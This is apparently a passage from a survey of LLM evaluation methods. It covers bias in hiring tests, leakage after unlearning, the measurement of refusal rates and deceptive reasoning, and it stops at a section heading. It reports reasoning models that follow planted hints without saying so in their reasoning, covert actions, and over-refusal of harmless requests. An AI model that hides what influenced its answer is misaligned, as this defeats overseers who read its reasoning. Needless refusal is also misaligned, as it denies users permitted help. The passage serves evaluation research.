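The right test items therefore depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Cases near the threshold are best for finding out whether a cue has any influence on decisions. Cases on which human experts disagree are a good source, because those chosen using one model's probabilities may be clear-cut for another model. Estimating how many people a system would treat differently requires the mix of cases that the system will handle in use. If 10% of a city's calls are ambiguous, and a cue changes the priority of one in five of those and none of the others, then it changes the priority of 2% of all calls. The measured rate would be 20% in a test with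 only ambiguous calls and 0% in a test with only clear ones.

### Hiring tests with realistic prompts

A change in the prompt can also bring cases closer to the threshold. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the names or pronouns that signalled race and gender. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Adding a real company's name, location and culture statement raised the gap in Mistral Small to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The racial gaps all favoured Black over white candidates, and the gender gaps favoured women.

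The gap in these three commercial models disappeared when they reasoned before answering, and returned when they were told that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The stricter standard could create a gap by moving the threshold into a region where the groups' scores differ, or the instruction could make race count for more. Interview decisions alone can't separate these explanations, but comparing probabilities with and without the instruction could help. Karvonen and Marks also had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older model in the strict condition because it rejected almost everyone, which leaves little room for a selection gap even if the model scores the groups differently.

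Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that internal signals of competence in open models varied with demographics even where the models' answers showed no gap.

Even a count of changed decisions can differ sharply from a selection gap. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The table shows results for four of the models, where a positive gap means the model favoured white candidates.

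| Model | Called back | Only white candidate called | Only Black candidate called | Pairs with different decisions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

GPT-oss-120b gave different decisions on five times as many pairs as Gemma, but its changes almost cancelled out, and its gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma changed few decisions but had a clear gap. Swapping one white-associated name for another might also have changed many of GPT-oss-120b's decisions, so the 11.7% of pairs on which its decisions differed may reflect sensitivity to names in general. An evaluator who looks only at group rates would miss this sensitivity. It would still be a fault, since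 an applicant who loses an interview because of a name is not helped when another applicant gains one.

### The four-fifths rule and the choice of cut-off

The four-fifths rule, the best-known American test for discrimination in hiring, compares only group selection rates. A selection process raises concern if one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies the rule together with a test of statistical significance. It reports selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants in data from the assessment company pymetrics. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

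The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and employers have used for nearly 50 years. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. By August, the EEOC had proposed rescinding them, Maurer (2026) reported in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*. Title VII itself has not changed, and according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its ban on practices that fall more heavily on one group without good reason.

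The rule shows how much selection depends on the cut-off. Suppose a model's scores for two groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and group A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. Only the cut-off changes between rows of the table.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap in points | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 4.0 | 0.96 | passes |
| 50% | 42% | 7.9 | 0.84 | passes |
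| 20% | 15% | 5.1 | 0.74 | fails |
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.7 | 0.65 | fails |

The process fails once the employer selects fewer than about 36% of group A. The gap in percentage points is widest at intermediate selection rates, but the ratio keeps falling as the employer becomes more selective. Comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates would also change the verdict in the first row, where the model rejects 10% of group A and 14% of group B, a ratio of 0.72.

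In Gao and colleagues' results, too, the ratio depends on the overall callback rate as well as the gap. The largest racial gap in their audit, Llama's 3 points, gives a ratio of about 0.93 because Llama called back 42% of candidates. In their gender test, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points and called back only about 25% of candidates, which gives a ratio of about 0.79. With a callback rate of 80%, the same gap would have given 0.93.

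The ratio alone also doesn't account for chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, found one failure in 34 comparisons, where Claude Sonnet selected 50.0% of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women. But that test used only 24 invented profiles. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), picking the top 50 candidates with the model GritLM gave an average ratio of 0.763. That fails the four-fifths rule, but the study put the threshold for statistical significance at 0.666, or 20 people selected from one group and 30 from the other.

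An evaluator who keeps each applicant's score can calculate the selection rates, their ratio and their margin of error at any cut-off an employer might use. Yes-or-no answers alone give these figures for a single cut-off, which the employer might not use.

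## Unlearning: is leftover probability leftover knowledge?

In an unlearning test, researchers change the model and keep the questions fixed, whereas in the tests described so far they changed the prompt and kept the model fixed. A developer may need to remove something a model has learned, such as a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book, without paying to retrain the model from scratch. Researchers call the material to remove the "forget set" and the material to keep the "retain set".

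*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) describes the aim of unlearning as eliminating the influence of the forget set while preserving the model's other abilities. A model that met this aim would behave like a retrained model, one given the same training without the forget set. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) sets the more practical aim that the model's replies should not reveal the information. The two aims conflict when an answer is easy to guess. If a retrained model would guess it in a fifth of its replies, an unlearned model that does the same meets the first aim but not the second.

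### How a greedy answer can hide a memory

Under greedy decoding, one wrong token can divert the whole reply. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, the model reproduced the next 36 exactly under greedy decoding. At the 37th, the correct token was only the second most probable, so the reply left the passage and didn't return to it. If the model had written that token, it would have reproduced the rest of the passage, because every later token was again the most probable. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%.

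Unlearning can make the beginning of an answer unlikely but leave the end likely once the model has produced the beginning. *Leak@k* reports on an unlearned model that still sometimes gave the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. The "4" had a probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign, but the final "0" had a probability of 0.86 after "£45.5". These figures are averages over just two leaking replies.

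In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword that answered the question. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper confidence bound on the leak rate exceeded 10%. The actual leak rates may be lower than these bounds. The test also can't distinguish keywords the model remembered from those it guessed.

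Greedy and sampled results do not always differ. Scholten and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and scored replies by how many words they shared with the correct answer. For two older methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the greedy scores of 0.32 and 0.33 matched the averages over sampled replies, so an evaluator interested in the typical reply would have learned nothing more from sampling. But individual replies varied considerably, so a user who asked repeatedly could get more of the answer than the average suggests.

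### The expected worst of k replies

*Leak@k*, by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, measures what such a user could obtain. It scores each of k independent replies from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak) and takes the expected value of the highest score:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

If every score is 0 or 1, this is the chance of at least one leak in k tries. To estimate it, the researchers draw n replies, where n is at least k, and sort their scores from s₁ (lowest) to s_n (highest), with s₀ set to 0. The estimate is

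Σ_j (s_j − s_(j−1)) × [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The part in square brackets is the share of all possible sets of k replies that include at least one from position j or higher.

Suppose four replies score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. There are six pairs. Five include a reply that scores at least 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 5/6. Three include the reply that scores 1, which contributes another 0.5 × 3/6. The total, 0.67, is the average of the higher score in each pair. Using every pair gives a steadier estimate than drawing two replies and keeping the higher score.

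The experiments used n = 200 and values of k up to 128. A single leak among the 200 replies therefore gives a question a leak@128 of 128/200, or 0.64. One lucky guess or one mistake by the scorer has the same effect.

The study used three benchmarks. On TOFU, the task was to make a small Llama model forget 20 of 200 invented authors, and a second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. MUSE-News has questions about BBC news stories, with answers short enough to score by word overlap. Word overlap would have failed on TOFU, where a reply that an author of historical fiction "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy" scored 0.8 although it was wrong. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

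Leakage rose with the number of tries, k, for nearly every method on TOFU and MUSE-News, and top-p mattered more than temperature. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost flat at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.2, but it grew with k at a temperature of 0.2 without top-p filtering. For example, if a harmless token has a probability of 0.73 and a leaking one 0.27, a top-p of 0.2 discards the leaking token, so it is never sampled. A temperature of 0.2 without top-p filtering lowers its probability to about 0.7%, which still gives a 59% chance of at least one leak in 128 tries. The larger effect of top-p depends largely on the extreme setting, since a top-p of 0.95 would have kept both tokens.

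### What the retrained model leaks

The study's results for TOFU include a model retrained without the 20 authors. The table shows leak@k at temperature 1 with no top-p filtering. NPO trains a model to give the forget-set answers less probability. LoUK and BLUR-NPO are other published methods. RULE-GradDiff, the study's own method, repeatedly samples a model's replies and trains against the ones that leak.

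| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

Only a model's excess over the retrained model, which had nothing to forget, is evidence of retained knowledge. Between one sample and 128, NPO rose from 0.206 to 0.745, but the retrained model also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622, because repeated sampling gives a model more chances to guess correctly and the scorer more chances to make a mistake. NPO's excess is 0.037 at one sample and 0.123 at 128.

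Some of the study's examples show how a retrained model can reach the right answer. A news story reported that Polish bus route 666, which runs to a town called Hel, would be renumbered 669. The model retrained without the story gave 669 in the worst of 64 samples, and a nearby number is a natural guess. On another question, the worst of 128 samples correctly said that Vodafone wanted to cut 11,000 jobs.

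Sampling can even weaken the evidence of retained knowledge when the unlearned model is compared with the retrained one. Under greedy decoding, the NPO model leaked on 19.0% of the TOFU questions and the retrained model on 8.3%, a difference of 10.7 percentage points. With one sampled reply per question, the rates were 20.5% and 16.8%, and the difference fell to 3.7 points.

*Leak@k* points out that the nearly constant average for a model with NPO's figures hides opposite changes. Questions that looked clean under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so again in only 62.4%. That is a good reason to distrust the average, but the retrained model shows much the same pattern. It leaked on 8.3% of questions under greedy decoding and had an overall leak rate of 16.8% under sampling. Even if those 8.3% of questions leaked in every sample, the remaining questions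 must have leaked in at least 9.3% of samples.

### Rankings that change with k

The researchers found that the methods kept nearly the same order as k and the sampling settings changed. LoUK and BLUR-NPO are an exception. LoUK leaks less than half as much at one sample and still slightly less at 64, but more at 128. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because when the researchers repeated the whole procedure 25 times for one model, the standard deviation at k = 128 was only 0.007. Their summary of each curve obscures the crossing. It fits

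leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ)

and gives similar growth rates, γ, of 0.141 for LoUK and 0.135 for BLUR-NPO. For LoUK, however, the fitted curve is too high at k = 8 (0.29 instead of 0.204) and too low at 128 (0.52 instead of 0.602), so it misses how quickly the leakage grows at the end.

A second ranking changes if methods are judged by how close they are to the retrained model. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), a study of classifiers, scores a method by the absolute difference between its accuracy on the forget set and that of a retrained model. By the same rule, NPO is the closest method in the table at one sample and LoUK is the closest at 128. RULE-GradDiff leaks the least, but it is the furthest from the retrained model at both sample counts, and its replies differ greatly from those of a model that never learned the information. RULE-GradDiff also has an advantage in the leakage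 test, because the same scorer selected leaking replies for its training and later measured its leakage.

The retrained model isn't an exact reference either. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of knowledge graphs, defines zero leakage as the retrained model's level, but notes that this level varies slightly with the random seed used for retraining.

### Below the baseline on average, above it on some questions

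Kim and colleagues found the same high baseline with a larger Llama model and a different scorer, GPT-4o. Their retrained model leaked on 23.75% of direct questions about the fictional TOFU authors it had never seen. They attribute this to similarities among the profiles, which let a model that has learned 180 of them guess a good deal about the other 20.

They also rewrote the questions without the authors' names. For instance, one question asks what career "the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" pursues. The table compares leak rates for the two kinds of question. RMU is a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set.

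| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |
| Retrained | 23.75% | 3.60% |

The RMU model leaked far less than the retrained model on direct questions, but on indirect questions it leaked four times as much as the retrained model and almost as much as the original. A leak rate below the retrained model's therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because unlearning may have suppressed the answer only for questions in a familiar form.

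Averages can hide retained knowledge within one set of questions too. If a retrained model leaks in 20% of its replies to each of two questions, an unlearned model that leaks in 0% of its replies to one and 40% to the other has the same average. In one TOFU example, despite its lower average, BLUR-NPO named an author's true field, leadership, in the worst of 128 samples, while the retrained model's worst reply named psychology.

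An evaluator should therefore compare the two models question by question, and preferably compare leak rates per reply rather than leak@128. Leak@128 can exaggerate a difference, as when rates of 5% and 1% become 99.9% and 72% after 128 tries, or hide it, as when rates of 30% and 10% both become almost exactly 100%. It is still the better measure for estimating what a persistent user could obtain.

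### Extraction of long passages

Guessing matters much less when the leak is a long passage. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B the first 50 tokens of 10,000 emails from its training data and calculated the probability that it would reproduce the next 50 exactly. As a control, they did the same with emails from another collection that the model had not seen. They counted an email as extracted if the model had at least a 90% chance of producing it within a given number of tries. At 500,000 tries, the extraction rate was 4.4% for the training emails and 0.3% for the unseen ones. When the required chance was lowered to 10%, the rate for unseen emails stayed effectively zero until more than 50,000 tries.

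*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports a similar control with books published after the models' training. The procedure extracted only the copyright notice from one 2025 novel, and that notice resembles those in other books. Leftover probability is thus good evidence of memory for long, distinctive text, but it may reflect only a guess for a short fact such as an author's genre.

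Greedy decoding can overstate extraction as well as understate it. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, but sampling does so only 36% of the time. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) compared greedy decoding with several random schemes on Llama and OPT models. Greedy decoding extracted the most on the first try, and the random schemes needed between 3 and 81 tries per passage to overtake it. After 30 tries, they extracted up to 2.14 times as many passages. Tiwari and Suh counted a passage as extracted after X tries if its probability exceeded 1/X, which guarantees only about a 63% chance that it would appear in those tries.

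The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can also reverse a comparison between models. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of tries.

### A score near chance

On the four-option WMDP questions, NPO's accuracy was 26% at every k and every sampling setting. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model appeared to have lost the knowledge. The researchers then added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and compared the probabilities of the options' full text. NPO chose the new option 94.2% of the time, so its 26% score had come from a model that was avoiding the other four answers. The original model chose the new option 12.4% of the time, and RMU chose it 62.5% of the time.

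This doesn't establish that the knowledge was still there, because a model that didn't know might also choose the fifth option. When the researchers removed the options and let the NPO model write freely, it produced gibberish or replaced words with placeholder symbols. That prevents a leak, but it also makes it impossible to test the model's knowledge through its replies. The researchers also had no retrained model for comparison.

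RMU shows the opposite problem with multiple-choice scores. When asked which genes from one flu virus would help another spread, a model trained with RMU chose a wrong option, which counted as successful unlearning under the accuracy score. But its written explanation named one of the genes in the correct answer.

### Which measure detects knowledge?

Dorna and colleagues tested the measures directly. They trained 30 small Llama models on data that included the forget set and 30 on similar data without it, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. They report the chance that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, where 0.5 means the measure is useless. Word overlap between the greedy reply and the correct answer scored 0.79, so models that had never seen the facts often looked as though they had.

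*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used the same design. The probability of the correct answer separated the groups better than word overlap did (0.816 against 0.722), but the order reversed for paraphrased versions of the two measures (0.707 against 0.832). *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which ran this kind of test on a model that also handles images, ranked a text-overlap measure first after accounting for robustness. Probabilities evidently don't detect knowledge consistently better than written replies do.

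A model can also still express knowledge in other words when its probability for one wording is low. In a case from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), unlearning reduced the probability score for one wording of the correct answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model replied with a different sentence that still contained the key term, "English".

Some knowledge may remain in the weights without appearing in any reply. Dorna and colleagues checked for this by training unlearned models on the forget set again. Many relearned the facts faster than the retrained model learned them for the first time, which would be hard to explain if nothing had remained. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also warns that testing only outputs can overestimate unlearning, and argues for comparing a model's internal representations with those of a retrained one.

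Retraining a large model for an evaluation is usually too expensive, and avoiding that expense is the reason for unlearning. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends negative controls on text the model has not seen, though confirming that a text was absent from the training data is often hard. For short facts, an evaluator could ask equally guessable questions about events after the model's training ended and use the share of correct answers to estimate how much of the remaining leakage is guesswork.

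## Refusal: how often must a model refuse to count as refusing?

For a harmful request to get a harmful reply, the model has to answer instead of refusing, and what it writes has to be specific or useful enough to count as harmful. A reply can meet one condition without the other, since a model may agree to help and then write nonsense, or decline and then supply much of what the user wanted. Evaluators differ in where they set the threshold for each condition and in how many times they submit each request, so two published refusal rates may not measure the same thing.

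### The same requests over seeds and temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At a given temperature, each seed gives a new random draw from the same probabilities. Another language model, the judge, labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of the requests. The table shows how often the label varied across the five seeds at a single temperature.

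| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

At temperature 0, the seed should make no difference. Rounding differences probably explain some of the variation, but the judge was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels on nine of those requests.

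On more than half of the requests with varying labels, the replies varied only between refusal and partial compliance. The label changed on an average of 24.9% of requests. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers that share to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowers it to 17.8%. Labels varied most where the harm is debatable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label on 89% of the 112 requests about copyright and on none of the 15 about self-harm.

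The study recommends sampling at least three replies per request, because the most common label among three of Llama's replies matched the most common label among all 20 for 95% of requests. This rule is sensible for finding a model's usual response but poor for finding harm, because a model that complies once in 20 tries gets the same majority label as one that never complies. One reply per request is enough to estimate the average compliance rate over a large set of requests, but identifying the risky requests requires sampling each one repeatedly.

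A higher temperature produced more varied labels but not more harm. In the same study, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put 90 requests to four models up to 100 times each. For three of the models, the failure rate barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from about 8% to 3%. Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, and only 1.7% of this model's replies at temperature 0 were harmful or failed to refuse, so most of the fall must have come from fewer gibberish replies.

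Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the average chance of a harmful reply can stay flat while the chance for individual requests changes. They sampled replies to 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of settings. The average stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. As the temperature rose, the chance fell for many requests but rose slightly from almost zero for others.

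Greedy decoding can still misrepresent how a model responds to a particular request. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten and colleagues compared greedy and sampled replies from three older models on 100 harmful requests, using a classifier that estimated the probability that each reply was harmful. For each model, they show one request in detail, and its 1,024 sampled replies scored well above the greedy reply on average. Over all 100 requests, the models generally looked robust under greedy decoding but not under sampling. However, these sampled results are upper confidence bounds, and even if all 1,024 replies to a request were harmless, the bound would be 0.45% at the study's 99% confidence level.

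### The log-odds of starting to refuse

Sampling whole replies is slow, so researchers who study the internal workings of models often use a quicker measure. Arditi and colleagues used it in 2024 in a study of how models represent refusal. The researcher chooses tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "I" (as in "I can't help with that") or "Sorry", and adds up their probabilities at the start of the reply. If the total is P_R, then

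refusal log-odds = log [P_R / (1 − P_R)]

The log-odds compare the probability of the refusal tokens with that of all other tokens together. If the refusal tokens "I" and "Sorry" have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.15, their total probability, P_R, is 0.90 and the log-odds are 2.2. Like the log-odds of an answer letter, this measure takes only one run of the model and can reveal weakened refusal before any greedy reply changes.

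The sign of the refusal log-odds does not always predict which token greedy decoding picks first. If the refusal token "I" has a probability of 0.45, "Here" 0.30 and "The" 0.25, the log-odds are negative, but greedy decoding still starts with "I". The response might also turn out to be compliant, since "I" can begin "I'd be happy to help".

A more serious limitation is that the measure ignores everything after the first token. A reply may begin with a refusal and then comply, or begin by agreeing and then decline. The probability of a harmful reply is

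P(harmful) = P_R × P(harmful | refusal opening) + (1 − P_R) × P(harmful | other opening)

Suppose two models each open with a refusal 95% of the time (P_R = 0.95), so both have refusal log-odds of 2.9. One model writes something harmful after 1% of its refusal openings and 20% of its other openings, so about 2% of all its replies are harmful. For the other model the figures are 10% and 90%, which makes the total 14%. Two models with the same log-odds can therefore differ sevenfold in how often they write something harmful. As with answer letters, researchers need to check the first token against complete replies, especially for models that reason before answering.

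### From a harm score to a success rate

Evaluators often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, even when nobody has disguised the requests. Many use a judge that grades each reply, then count the grades above a cut-off. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used the formula

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the reply is. A refusal always scores 0. They counted a score above 0.5 as a success, so a reply rated 3 on both scales (a score of exactly 0.5) did not count, while one rated 4 and 3 did.

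Moving the cut-off can change which of two models looks safer. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives each reply one of five scores, and they counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. Suppose the judge scores 100 replies from each of two models as follows.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 88 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful replies, cut-off 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
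| Harmful replies, cut-off 0.75 | 5% | 8% |

Model A gives more replies that are somewhat harmful, and Model B gives more that are very harmful. The right cut-off depends on whether a vague or incomplete answer to these requests could do damage. Publishing the full distribution of scores would let readers apply their own cut-off.

Broadwater found that the definition of failure greatly affected the gap between two real models, but not their ranking. The table shows the share of each model's 9,000 replies at temperature 0 that counted as failures.

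| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also other replies that fail to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Some evaluators instead search replies for standard refusal phrases and count the request as successful if they find none. This ignores whether the reply contains anything harmful. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. All 50 requests succeeded at least once by keyword matching, compared with 50% by the graded judge's scores. The replies included incoherent and irrelevant text.

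Judges also make mistakes, and these can create a difference between equally safe models. If a share α of replies is truly harmful, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful replies caught) × α + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's replies are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both models, yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge caught 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flagged 30% of its harmless ones, but caught only 76% of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones. An evaluator needs to check the judge's errors separately for each model.

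### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

A multiple-choice test needs no judge, but it may give a different result than an open-ended one. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Open-ended scores were higher by 4.8 percentage points on a bias test, 5.7 on a truthfulness test and 19.6 on a sycophancy test. A computer program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

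Switching formats also reversed the order of two models. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's view in 57.1% of multiple-choice answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 42.1%. In open-ended answers, the rates were 60.0% and 75.0%. Gringras did not compare the formats on refusal, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But a multiple-choice question about a harmful request can test only whether a model picks the safe response, not what it would write to a user.

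### Asking once and asking repeatedly

If a user asks only once, the relevant figure is the average chance of a harmful reply. If the user can keep asking, it is the chance of at least one harmful reply, which may rank models differently. Suppose Model C has a 20% chance of replying harmfully to a tenth of requests and never does so on the rest, while Model D has a 0.1% chance on every request. Model C is worse on a single attempt, averaging 2% against 0.1%, but with enough independent attempts Model D will probably reply harmfully to any given request, while Model C will do so for only a tenth of them.

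| Tries per request | Model C: requests with a harmful reply | Model D: requests with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |

Angell and colleagues observed such a reversal. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more.

*The Instability of Safety* estimated that a user would need a median of two tries to get a model to comply, counting only the 454 combinations of model and request (13% of the total) in which the model had complied at least once. In the other 87%, the model did not comply in any of 20 replies, which is still compatible with a compliance rate of up to 14%. Estimating the risk over millions of uses requires many more samples or the forecasting methods described earlier.

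Dangerous instructions, like a leaked password, can cause harm after a single reply, so the chance of at least one harmful reply is the better measure. If each reply does separate harm, as an insult does, the average rate of harmful replies gives the expected total for a given number of replies.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all these tests, so evaluators also need to count refusals of harmless requests. Gringras used two sets of requests designed for this, XSTest and OR-Bench. Six models refused 30.9% of the harmless requests on average, and GPT-5.2 refused 57.1%.

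Results also depend on how replies are scored. Gringras compared keyword matching with a language-model judge on 11,622 replies and found weak agreement (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Keyword matching would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In one case, DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests appeared to change by −14.2 points when scored with keywords, but by +3.6 when scored by the judge.

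Refusal log-odds can show whether a model became safer by better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or only by refusing more of everything. Suppose training raises the refusal log-odds by 1 on every request, and the opening of a reply reliably predicts the rest. The refusal rate then rises from 95% to 98% on one harmful request, which cuts failures by more than half, and from 10% to 23% on one harmless request. Greedy decoding would miss both changes, because the model still refuses the first request and answers the second.

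Asking again helps users with harmless requests as well as those with harmful ones. If each try is independent, a harmless request with a 30% chance of refusal has a 2.7% chance of being refused three times in a row.

All of these rates depend on which requests the evaluator labelled harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answered it would count as unsafe in that test, even though refusing it could count as a failure in a test for needless refusals.

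## Deception: hidden influence, and acts that count only when taken

A model can deceive by hiding what led it to an answer, by stating something it doesn't believe, or by secretly doing something its instructions don't allow. Evaluators testing for hidden influence use flipped answers to decide which answers to examine. When they test for covert action, they count the acts the model takes, and it is less clear that a shift in an act's probability matters if the act never happens.

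### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

Developers hope to oversee reasoning models by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering. This works only if the reasoning mentions whatever influenced the answer. The usual test adds a hint that favours one option, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that option, the evaluator checks whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

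*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions at temperature zero, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that favoured a wrong option. Depending on the model, the hints switched an average of 20.2% (MiniMax-M2.5) to 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B) of answers to the hinted option. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

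The rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. The judge decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "professor said" and used judges only when it found none. For hints from a professor, the judge counted 53.9% of cases as acknowledged, and the second method counted 97.3%.

A follow-up paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which the model gave the hinted answer. It searched the reasoning and the visible reply separately for words related to the hint.

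| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In one case, Step-3.5-Flash worked out the right answer to an anatomy question, noted that the supposed answer key listed C, then decided to follow the key and replied only "C".

Part of the gap between reasoning and reply comes from the format, because the prompt asked for exactly one answer and a single-letter reply can't mention the hint. The keywords also included common words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can appear in thousands of words of reasoning for unrelated reasons. The 11.8% with no keyword may therefore understate how often the reasoning left out the hint, although some models may have referred to it in other words.

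### Influence without a flip, and flips without influence

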